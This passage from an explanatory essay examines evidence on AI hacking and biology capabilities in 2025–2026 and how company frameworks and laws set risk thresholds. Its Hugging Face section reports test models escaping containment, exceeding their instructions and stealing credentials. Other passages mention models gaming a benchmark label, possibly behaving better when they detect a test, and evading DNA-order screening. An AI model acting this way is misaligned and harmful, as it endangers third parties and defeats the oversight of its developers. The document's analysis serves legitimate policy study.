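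The security startup AISLE also says that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. But it's easier to recognise a flaw that someone has already found than to find it among millions of lines of code. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's main advantages in this work were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. These advantages improve an existing ability, but they are valuable to a company with few people to check the results.

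The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model did not break the trend, given its larger size and the time that had passed, but had still crossed a threshold at which AI hacking became frightening. These claims are compatible because steady improvement can still cross a dangerous threshold at a particular time.

### The evidence for Astra's rating

OpenAI gives a model its highest rating for hacking, Critical, if the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new strategy for a complete attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra met this standard. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded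 that Astra did, which meant the company had to strengthen its safeguards before release.

Astra's perfect score on the existing test of 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine was the weakest evidence. In one task, Astra failed to build a working attack from the flaw OpenAI gave it and instead used a different flaw it remembered from its training data. On the replacement test of 20 more recent flaws, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws, which it can't have remembered from training. The expert tests, in which Astra broke through the protections of a browser and an operating system, were stronger evidence still, although two targets are not "many".

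An outside company, Irregular, tested Astra on current software and hardware without planting any flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these results:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra solved 38% of all the challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 15%. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels don't reliably show which challenges are hard for AI. Astra also found a serious flaw in a widely used database program that would let an attacker with network access run commands on the server.

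Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's rating and OpenAI's own expert tests. The two organisations may have meant different things by "hardened", or OpenAI's experts may have been better at using the model. In September, the public evidence showed that the model could sometimes break into well-protected systems, and OpenAI had to judge whether it did so often enough to justify the higher rating. OpenAI had an obvious commercial interest in a lower rating, so its choice of the higher one deserves some weight.

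Better evidence for the second condition came three months later from Zero Energy, a simulated company network built by the AI Security Institute (AISI). It was much better protected than The Last Ones and had no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models took control of the research section in every completed attempt, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the models started with only the goal. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which no model had done in the institute's earlier simulations.

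Irregular's broader set of challenges shows a less abrupt improvement between the same two models than this attack does, where the change from no successes to all successes looks like a new ability. The median attempt at the attack then fell from 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a well-run company's network. It had automatic protection on each computer but no security staff or AI system responding to alarms. A setup mistake also gave the models better starting access than the institute intended, and one of Windows' protections was switched off because it did not work well in the simulation. However, Zero Energy lacked the forgotten computers and careless users that usually make real networks easier to attack. The institute had also disabled the models' safeguards, so the results show what Astra can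 do without them, which may be more than an ordinary customer can get it to do.

Nobody has publicly shown that Astra can beat defenders who are watching for it. When Irregular tested how well models avoid detection, Astra succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Astra was much better at breaking in.

Astra's abilities are also not first-of-kind by the definition used so far. Governments and specialist companies could already find unknown flaws in browsers and phones and use them to break in. Astra needs less human help to do this and may make it far cheaper. If thousands of copies of Astra could attack thousands of well-protected targets in the same week, that might be something nobody could do before, but no test has yet shown that they can.

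### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

Officials saw few signs of extra harm for months after Mythos Preview appeared. On 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, according to Martin, companies were finding far more flaws, but experts still had not seen attackers exploit flaws more often.

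Three weeks later, the NCSC described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks put services out of action and others gave the attackers access they could use later. One of the hacking tools involved was reportedly used in an October break-in at the European Commission.

Martin reports that the AI-driven tools worked faster and searched more exhaustively than people working without them, learned from failure immediately and didn't tire. But because the weaknesses were old, the NCSC thought good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The tools were also noisy and so easy to detect, though the agency warned that future versions might be harder to detect. A year earlier, OpenAI's Fouad Matin had told Axios that a defended organisation would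 catch this kind of persistent, brute-force attack fairly easily.

The security company Sophos (2026), which protects more than 625,000 organisations, similarly found that AI was helping both attackers and defenders do familiar things faster, and called evidence of entirely new types of attack "limited rather than absent". The NCSC also expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient without changing what they want (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026).

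Many of the attackers used cheap open models, which were well behind the best closed ones. GLM-5.2, the most capable open model that AISI had tested by the summer, got about as far through The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025, and stalled well before the end. A full run cost about $46, while a run with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse, cost about $1.19. The NCSC has not said which models the attackers used, and some may have had newer ones. But if models like these caused much of the rise, the harm came from abilities that the leading companies' models had passed many months earlier.

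An earlier case also suggests that attackers don't need unusual techniques. In November 2025, Anthropic disrupted an espionage campaign that used its models, and gave the campaign the maximum score of 100 on its risk scale. The campaign stood out because the spies had built software around the model that linked the stages of an attack, so the model could carry them out with little help.

Figures from Japan suggest a sharp increase in harm. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026) reports that the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, about 52 a day. In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, or under seven a day. Many of the October breaches are thought to involve AI, but the total covers all breaches by unauthorised access, whether or not AI was involved. A single break-in at a supplier could also lead many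 of its customers to file reports, so there may have been fewer attacks than reports.

The number of known software flaws has risen too. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports that the total for the year had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, which implies that the number of exploited flaws has also doubled, from at most about 700 to about 1,400.

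Even a doubling in recorded flaws doesn't mean that twice as many people were harmed, because a flaw in an obscure program counts the same as a flaw in every iPhone. More recorded flaws can also be a good sign, because developers can usually repair a flaw only after someone has found it.

### What the timing can't prove

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and the NCSC dates the rise in attacks from the same month, but the agency's account gives little reason to suspect a connection. It mainly blames open models and illegally resold access to closed ones, and most people could not use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities at first. Some of the resold access could have been to Astra, so the account doesn't rule out a connection.

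At about the same time, open models also improved, and criminals got hold of ready-made software for running them. The record number of repairs may have shown attackers where to look. After the summer's warnings, investigators may have searched harder for signs of AI and so found more. AI-assisted attacks can also become more common while the total number of attacks stays the same, if criminals switch to new tools. That might explain why officials saw no general rise in early November but a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks three weeks later.

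The lack of a known catastrophe over the summer doesn't prove much either. Epoch AI notes that sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 launched without causing one. But it launched with safeguards, and defenders were using similar models to find and fix flaws before attackers could use them. Spies also try to avoid detection, and counts of break-ins leave out any that nobody has discovered.

To show that a particular model increased harm, investigators would have to identify the model behind many attacks and estimate what the same attackers would have achieved without it. They can sometimes identify the model when a company keeps records of how customers use it, but rarely when an attacker has downloaded an open model.

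### The Hugging Face break-in

A breach reported in July 2026 was new in a way that the autumn attacks were not. The AI company Hugging Face said that an autonomous AI system had broken into its computers, and the following week OpenAI said the system was its own. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), models that OpenAI was testing had escaped from their closed test environment and compromised parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's service. They carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* quotes OpenAI calling it "an unprecedented cyber incident".

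OpenAI later explained that it was running the models on a hacking test called ExploitGym at the time. It had removed or reduced some of their guardrails for the test and had asked them to attack the test's targets, but not Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that the models gained access to internal datasets and credentials. Experts told the magazine that the incident was far from the worst misbehaviour that safety researchers worry about.

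The Hugging Face break-in was a new way for harm to come about, but not a first-of-kind capability, because companies have long had intruders in their computers. Most estimates of hacking risk start with the number of people who want to carry out an attack and assume that fear of the police deters many of them. That approach doesn't work here, because nobody wanted this attack. The number of such accidents depends on how many capable models companies run, how well they contain them and how often the models exceed their instructions.

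Martin reports that similar accidents followed over the summer, when models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all reached real systems during security tests. In most of these new events, the models exploited old weaknesses by basic means, such as reusing passwords or keys that someone had left exposed.

After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how likely its models were to do something similar. It gave them the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in.

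This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test with the incident in mind, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. OpenAI warns that finding no failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. If Astra did exceed its instructions, it would be better at breaking into systems than the models that broke into Hugging Face.

So far, ordinary criminals with cheap tools have probably done more damage than these accidents. But after the break-in, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its systems. This one visible event drew a faster response than years of warnings about unrepaired flaws. That supports the case for watching for new kinds of incident even when they cause little of the total harm.

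### Biology on paper

In biology, researchers have mostly measured uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the tools they had before. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 describes a study in which people without expert training tried to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those who could use an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet. The models dated from 2025 or earlier.

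Odds are easy to misread. They are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 4.7 times the odds does not mean 4.7 times as many successes:

| Success with the internet only | Success at 4.7 times the odds | Increase in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 3.4 times |
| 30% | 67% | 2.2 times |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 times |

The gain is large in each case. A newer study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), found something similar across eight sets of written and computer-based problems. Novices with AI models from 2025 were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets for which expert results were available. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. Neither study included physical lab work.

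In OpenAI's tests, Astra also did better than most experts at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates to write down procedures they had used and introduce mistakes, then tested whether the model could identify and correct them. Astra answered 48% of the 156 questions correctly and refused some of the others. OpenAI's threshold was 36%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but that figure is uncertain because only twelve experts took the test. The test also didn't measure whether a person in a laboratory would notice that something had gone wrong and describe it accurately, which has to happen before the model can help.

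### Biology in the laboratory

The best evidence on physical work comes from a randomised trial that the research group Active Site ran from June to August 2025 and reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The group assigned 153 novices to use either the leading AI models of the time or only the internet while attempting laboratory tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence.

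AI made no significant difference to how many people completed the work. In the group with AI, 5.2% finished (about four people), compared with 6.6% (about five) in the internet group.

With so few finishers, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13%, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting it. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. For example, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from a reduction of about a quarter to an increase of more than two and a half times.

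The trial is evidence against AI having a very large effect. If success requires both a good plan and good lab skills, and the two are independent, then tripling the share of people with a good plan would also triple the share who finished. About fifteen people in the AI group would have finished instead of four. The most likely explanation is that planning wasn't the novices' main obstacle. With weeks to work, they could find usable instructions online, but they still had to keep cells alive and avoid contamination.

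The 2025 trial doesn't settle what a novice could do with Astra. Its participants used models more than a year older, and some had little practice getting good answers from AI. A newer model might be much better at using a photograph or a list of symptoms to diagnose what went wrong. But the physical obstacles are the same, so a higher score on written questions isn't enough to show that the result would change.

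### AI-designed viruses

The clearest candidate for a first-of-kind capability in biology came from experts rather than novices. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute published *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*. They used Evo, a family of AI models trained on DNA much as chatbots are trained on text, to design complete genomes based on a small, well-studied bacteriophage (a virus that infects bacteria). They made nearly 300 of the designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses.

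Scientists could already build a known virus from its sequence and change a few genes at a time. But the new genomes differed from any known natural one, and one of them used a protein from a distant relative that scientists had tried and failed to fit into this virus by hand. Mixtures of the new viruses also killed bacteria that had become resistant to the original. Whether this was a first depends on how the outcome is defined. These were the first working viruses whose whole genomes a computer composed, but not the first viruses unlike any in nature, because scientists have been breeding and altering viruses for decades.

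About 95% of the designs failed, and the researchers had to build and test them to find out which ones worked. This was practical because the virus has a tiny genome, grows within hours and is harmless to people. Evo's developers had also left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. The study shows that AI can design a simple virus, but it provides little evidence about how well AI could design a dangerous one.

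General-purpose models have made less progress in this direction. OpenAI tests whether its models can predict the results of unpublished experiments, which would reduce the trial and error involved in designing proteins and viruses. OpenAI gives these scores, where higher is better:

| What the model predicts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's mark for concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an altered virus shell will assemble | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
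| How mutations change a human protein | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which animals' cells a bat coronavirus can enter | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

Astra also fell short on a fourth test, which involved predicting how viruses and their hosts would evolve. Its hacking scores on Irregular's challenges, however, had more than doubled. A model's progress in one dangerous field is therefore a poor guide to its progress in another.

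OpenAI set these marks with the help of a survey of 14 outside experts and expects to revise them. It uses harmless experiments as stand-ins for dangerous ones. Designing a fair test is difficult. In an older test, the model had to pick which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. OpenAI retired it partly because some unfinished versions of its models had inferred from a label in the software that there was only one right answer.

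The research group SecureBio, which tested Astra for OpenAI, found clearer gains on some other tasks. Astra was among the first models it had tested that could design plausible proteins within its time and computing limits. When SecureBio asked models to reproduce specialised biological AI models from published papers, Astra reached 83% of the published performance and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 69%. This ability may matter more than Astra's own predictions, because a general model that can build and run specialised tools doesn't need to have their abilities itself.

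### From a test to the world

Hacking tests closely resemble real hacking, since the model types commands into a computer in both. At Hugging Face, a test turned into a real break-in without anyone intending it. Once a model can complete an attack in a realistic simulation, an attacker mainly needs access to the model and a target no better defended than the simulated one.

After designing a virus, someone still has to buy materials, keep cells alive, build the virus and test it, and several of those steps depend on skills that are hard to learn from text. The phage designers had those skills, but most of the novices in the 2025 trial did not. A first-of-kind design may therefore come years before anyone can use it to cause harm, or may never lead to harm.

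Failure is also a bigger setback in biology. GPT-6.2 Astra could attack Zero Energy again for $168, and the result would be clear within a day. A failed biology experiment may waste weeks, and the experimenter often can't tell which step went wrong. Even if a model's advice is equally good in both fields, a hacker can try many more times.

These physical obstacles give defenders more time, but only while people who lack the skills can't easily get the work done for them. Companies already synthesise DNA and run experiments for customers, and laboratory robots could take over some of the work that novices find hardest. OpenAI also reports that Astra gave the first answer to earn full marks on SecureBio's test of evading the checks that suppliers use to catch dangerous orders, although reviewers were unsure whether the answer would work in practice.

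## How AI companies and laws set their thresholds

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High threshold for increases in existing dangers and a Critical threshold for new kinds of danger. Both concern severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI must have strong safeguards ready before releasing a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, the safeguards must also be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

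| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps novices make known weapons | Helps experts create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a known or new biological one without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out new attack strategies from a broad goal |
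| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

The High conditions and most of the Critical ones describe later improvements and diffusion. Skilled people can already make known pathogens, and government hackers can already find unknown flaws in well-protected systems. Producing a new model in a fifth of the time is a gain in speed. The clearest first-of-kind capability among the Critical conditions is creating a new biological or chemical threat.

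Most of the Critical conditions involve a model that can do the work without people. That is a good reason for strict rules, but one based on scale rather than novelty, because the shortage of skilled people has long limited how many serious attacks anyone can carry out.

### The "net new" test

OpenAI tracks a capability if the danger it poses is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. To judge whether a danger is net new, OpenAI compares it with what the tools of about 2021 made possible. A change in the danger's scale, its cost or who could cause it can count as new.

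Suppose breaking into a hospital's network would have cost a gang $1 million in 2021, and AI cuts that to $10,000. The break-in was already possible, but doing it for $10,000 counts as net new. So does doing it for $900,000, because the test sets no minimum improvement. Almost any gain can pass if someone describes the outcome precisely enough.

Capabilities are therefore excluded mostly because they fail the other criteria. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion partly because it didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm. It moved nuclear weapons to a list of subjects for further research, partly because nobody can study them fully without classified information.

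The net new test is a poor definition of novelty, but it has a practical advantage. Its baseline is fixed at 2021, so a danger still counts after a rival releases a model that also poses it.

OpenAI based its criteria partly on those of Meta, whose first framework, from February 2025, has a similar test with a very different baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) quotes Meta's rule that a model is critical only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Under this rule, two equally dangerous models can both avoid being classed as critical because either could replace the other. For example, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview could both complete the same simulated attack in April 2026. If a criminal could have used either model for a real attack, neither was essential to it.

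Williams and colleagues compare this kind of reasoning to the case of a worker who develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's operator could argue that its own failure to protect the worker made no difference. Some courts would reject that argument and hold all five operators liable.

### Astra reaches the top threshold

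OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The rule had its first real test in the summer of 2026.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules |
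| 18 August | Announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that OpenAI may have been the first leading AI company to commit to slowing the release of one of its models because of hacking risks. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily.

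OpenAI slowed its work on Astra but did not halt it completely. It continued work that met the new security rules, and restarted the large run four days before it formally rated the model Critical. It announced the rating and its approval of the safeguards on the same day. Read literally, the halt rule may never have applied, because OpenAI had judged the safeguards good enough by the time it decided that Astra was Critical.

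A stricter reading would count from 7 August. The framework calls for extra safeguards during development if OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical, but it is unclear whether a forecast also triggers the halt. This gap is serious because a company will usually suspect that a model has crossed a threshold before it can prove it.

Outsiders also can't easily check whether OpenAI met its own standard. In the announcements before Astra's release, the company described many safeguards but never set out a general Critical standard to judge them by. In the framework published with *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised a further update before any model reached Critical. It was still promising to revise the framework on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and two weeks later it rated Astra by the 2025 definitions.

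*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique written when the 2025 version appeared, warned that the framework wasn't much of a commitment because it didn't say how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. Astra's test results show why this matters. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 59%, but about one request in twelve still got past its refusals. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting past them within eight tries. OpenAI has further layers of protection, including separate programs that look for misuse and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts, but the framework doesn't specify how low the combined failure rate must be.

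The threshold changed how OpenAI monitored Astra. After the finding of 7 August, OpenAI began monitoring all of Astra's work with software tools, instead of only its training and tests. If the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers.

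It is harder to credit the threshold with the two-week training pause. OpenAI says the pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra. That accident might have led to a similar pause even if OpenAI had never defined a Critical level. The threshold worked fairly well as an alarm, but only 27 days passed between the first warning and the release, and the company that built the model decided when the danger was under control.

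Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, did not follow its example. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Its own models also reached real systems during tests that summer, which casts some doubt on that claim.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. The company promised specific safeguards at specific levels of capability, and implied that it would pause if it couldn't provide them. It dropped the implied promise in version 3.0, published in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons, including that capability thresholds had proved much harder to use than it expected.

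In biology, the main example, Anthropic's models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show from those tests that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies didn't settle the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended. Anthropic added safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

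The company had also hoped that governments would respond as models crossed thresholds, but they mostly did not. Some of the protections it had planned for later levels were beyond what a single company could provide. The research organisation RAND concluded in a study that nobody could yet reliably protect a model from theft by the most capable states, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

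In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe another problem, which is that a company has a reason not to admit it has crossed a threshold if crossing it forces a pause. They were initially critical of the new policy but came to think that honesty about its limits was better than a promise Anthropic probably wouldn't keep. They still worry that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Both points are reasonable, since a strict rule for first-of-kind capabilities may make a company more careful about building them and less willing to report them.

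Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, sets separate thresholds for known and new biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the first if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the second if it could replace a leading specialist on a well-funded team trying to develop a new weapon with effects comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. Without the model, the team would need to recruit one of the few hundred people with that expertise. Anthropic judges this against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

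This resembles OpenAI's distinction between High and Critical, but crossing Anthropic's threshold for new weapons would change the company's own obligations much less than reaching Critical changes OpenAI's. Anthropic promises to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses of its models, and to advise governments on detecting and responding to the threat. It thinks such a capability calls for much stronger protections, including security against well-funded thieves, but it recommends these for the whole industry and doesn't promise to adopt them alone.

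Anthropic promises to delay development in some cases. If it has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It makes a similar promise if all its close competitors have strong safeguards. Neither promise applies if a close competitor lacks strong safeguards, although Anthropic says it may still choose to pause.

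Anthropic's threshold for automated research has been hard to define. Models can cross it if they could replace all of the company's research staff at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progresses twice as fast as before, plausibly because of automation. In July, Anthropic clarified that the second condition isn't met if AI tools merely keep progress at its old pace while other sources of progress slow down. This makes sense for detecting runaway acceleration, but AI could take over much of the research without meeting that condition.

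The policy sets no threshold for hacking. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 removed earlier references to it without explanation, perhaps because Anthropic considers a catastrophe from hacking unlikely. But two months later, the company restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. A company can respond to a danger without a formal threshold, but outsiders cannot then tell in advance when it will.

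Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 depends less on novelty than OpenAI's. Its "critical capability levels" for weapons and hacking concern how much additional severe harm a model could help cause, whether or not the harm is new in kind. Like Anthropic, the company thinks some protections do little good unless the whole industry adopts them. Williams and colleagues quote a passage that allows the company to relax security for a model whose abilities aren't meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security.

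### Moving baselines

That passage relies on marginal risk (the risk a model adds), which is a sensible measure where AI makes an old danger worse. If a library book explains a procedure just as well as a model does, the model's refusal to explain it protects nobody. Koessler and colleagues recommend marginal risk for such dangers, but they want companies to state the increase in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would mean far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

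The result depends on what the company compares the model with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. With the second kind, each new model raises the baseline for the next:

risk added by one release = risk after it − risk before it

total added risk = risk after the last release − risk before the first

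Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe starts at 0.1%, and companies approve any release that adds no more than 0.1 percentage points. If ten companies each release three models in a year, and each model adds the full 0.1 points, all thirty would pass and the chance would rise to 3.1%. If the limit were instead a total increase of one percentage point over the original 0.1%, the eleventh release would fail.

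A company can also pass a marginal test by splitting a large step into small ones. If a model would add 0.3 points, the company could release two weaker versions first, so that each of the three releases adds only 0.1. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* makes this point and suggests that a limit on how fast risk may rise would at least be harder to avoid, though it says no one appears to have proposed one. Even with such a limit, total risk would rise faster with more companies unless they all shared a single limit.

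Comparison with rivals makes the problem worse. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks in October 2025 referred to such comparisons in some form. OpenAI, for example, may reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change, and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also remain more protective than the other developer, but this still allows it to lower its safeguards most of the way to the level of its least careful rival.

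The companies have a point, because a closed model's refusal to help with an attack prevents less harm once anyone can download a model that will help. Since open models have recently been only months behind closed ones in hacking, some safeguards may lose much of their value within a year.

But they don't lose all of it. Williams and colleagues point out that an attacker may not know which model would help most, may find it hard to switch, or may combine the strengths of two models. The argument also fails for accidents. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%, and one developer's carelessness doesn't excuse the other's. Companies also can't easily check their rivals' safeguards, because much of the information is secret.

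A fixed baseline becomes less useful once models have clearly passed what was possible in 2021. Every later model will pass it too, so the comparison no longer shows which release greatly increased the risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes both approaches in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) without settling on one. A company could report both the increase since the last release, to show which model caused a jump, and the increase since 2021, to show whether the total had become too high.

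### What the laws use as triggers

Lawmakers have mostly avoided the question of novelty by tying legal duties to the computing power used to train a model. They count the individual calculations, or operations, in training:

| Rules | What they cover | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Assess and reduce the risks, and proceed only if they are acceptable |
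| California's SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Largely the same developers as in California, from January 2027 | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident |
| NIST's draft guidance on misuse | Developers that choose to follow it | None that are binding |

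Computing power is easy to measure before anyone knows what a model can do, but it is a poor indicator of whether a capability is new or dangerous. Training GPT-3 took roughly a thirtieth of the European threshold, and AlphaFold took far less than GPT-3. A specialised biology model could have a first-of-kind capability while staying far below both legal thresholds.

The European law defines the relevant models as those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^25 operations, but models below that threshold can also qualify. Because the definition depends on the most advanced models at the time, a model could in principle stop meeting it as better ones appear, without becoming any less dangerous.

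The EU Code of Practice, which companies can choose to follow to show that they comply with the law, lists four risks that they must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For weapons, it covers both lower barriers for attackers and greater damage from an attack, so improvements and diffusion count as well as first-of-kind capabilities. Companies choose their own capability tiers, but the tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. According to Williams and colleagues, the code appears to let companies use a rival's open model as the baseline for protection against theft, but they are less sure about other safeguards.

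The European and Californian rules can make a company consider dangers that its own criteria leave out. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025, but the *Frontier Governance Framework* it wrote to meet those rules has risk tiers for harmful manipulation.

California sets a much lower bar for harm than OpenAI does. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The harm doesn't have to be new. A cyberattack of this kind that did $2 billion in damage would qualify, but it would be far too small to count as severe harm under OpenAI's framework.

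SB 53 also limits the problem of moving baselines. It excludes risk from information that is already public in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the class of general-purpose models that includes chatbots. A developer can therefore cite a textbook to show that information is already public, but not a rival's chatbot. NIST's voluntary draft guidance similarly recommends comparing a model with the tools attackers already have.

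The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which included 100 deaths or serious injuries. The governor signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that removed the ban and brought the bill close to California's SB 53. That law has no such ban either, so a company can meet its reporting duties and still release a model that it considers dangerous.

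Both state laws let companies choose their own capability thresholds, but the companies' frameworks are poor by the standards of older industries. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. Low scores are unsurprising in a young industry, but vague promises are a particular problem when a law requires companies to keep the promises they publish. A company that commits to halt at a precise threshold can break the law by continuing, so it takes on much more legal risk than one that promises only appropriate measures.

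## Which capabilities to test and regulate first

Companies and regulators have too little money and staff to test for every danger, so they need a rule for choosing. In The Regulatory Review in 2025, Kevin Frazier proposed spending most regulatory effort on "threshold-crossing capabilities", AI abilities that let malicious people do things that used to be impossible or impractical.

### Frazier's proposal and his own cases

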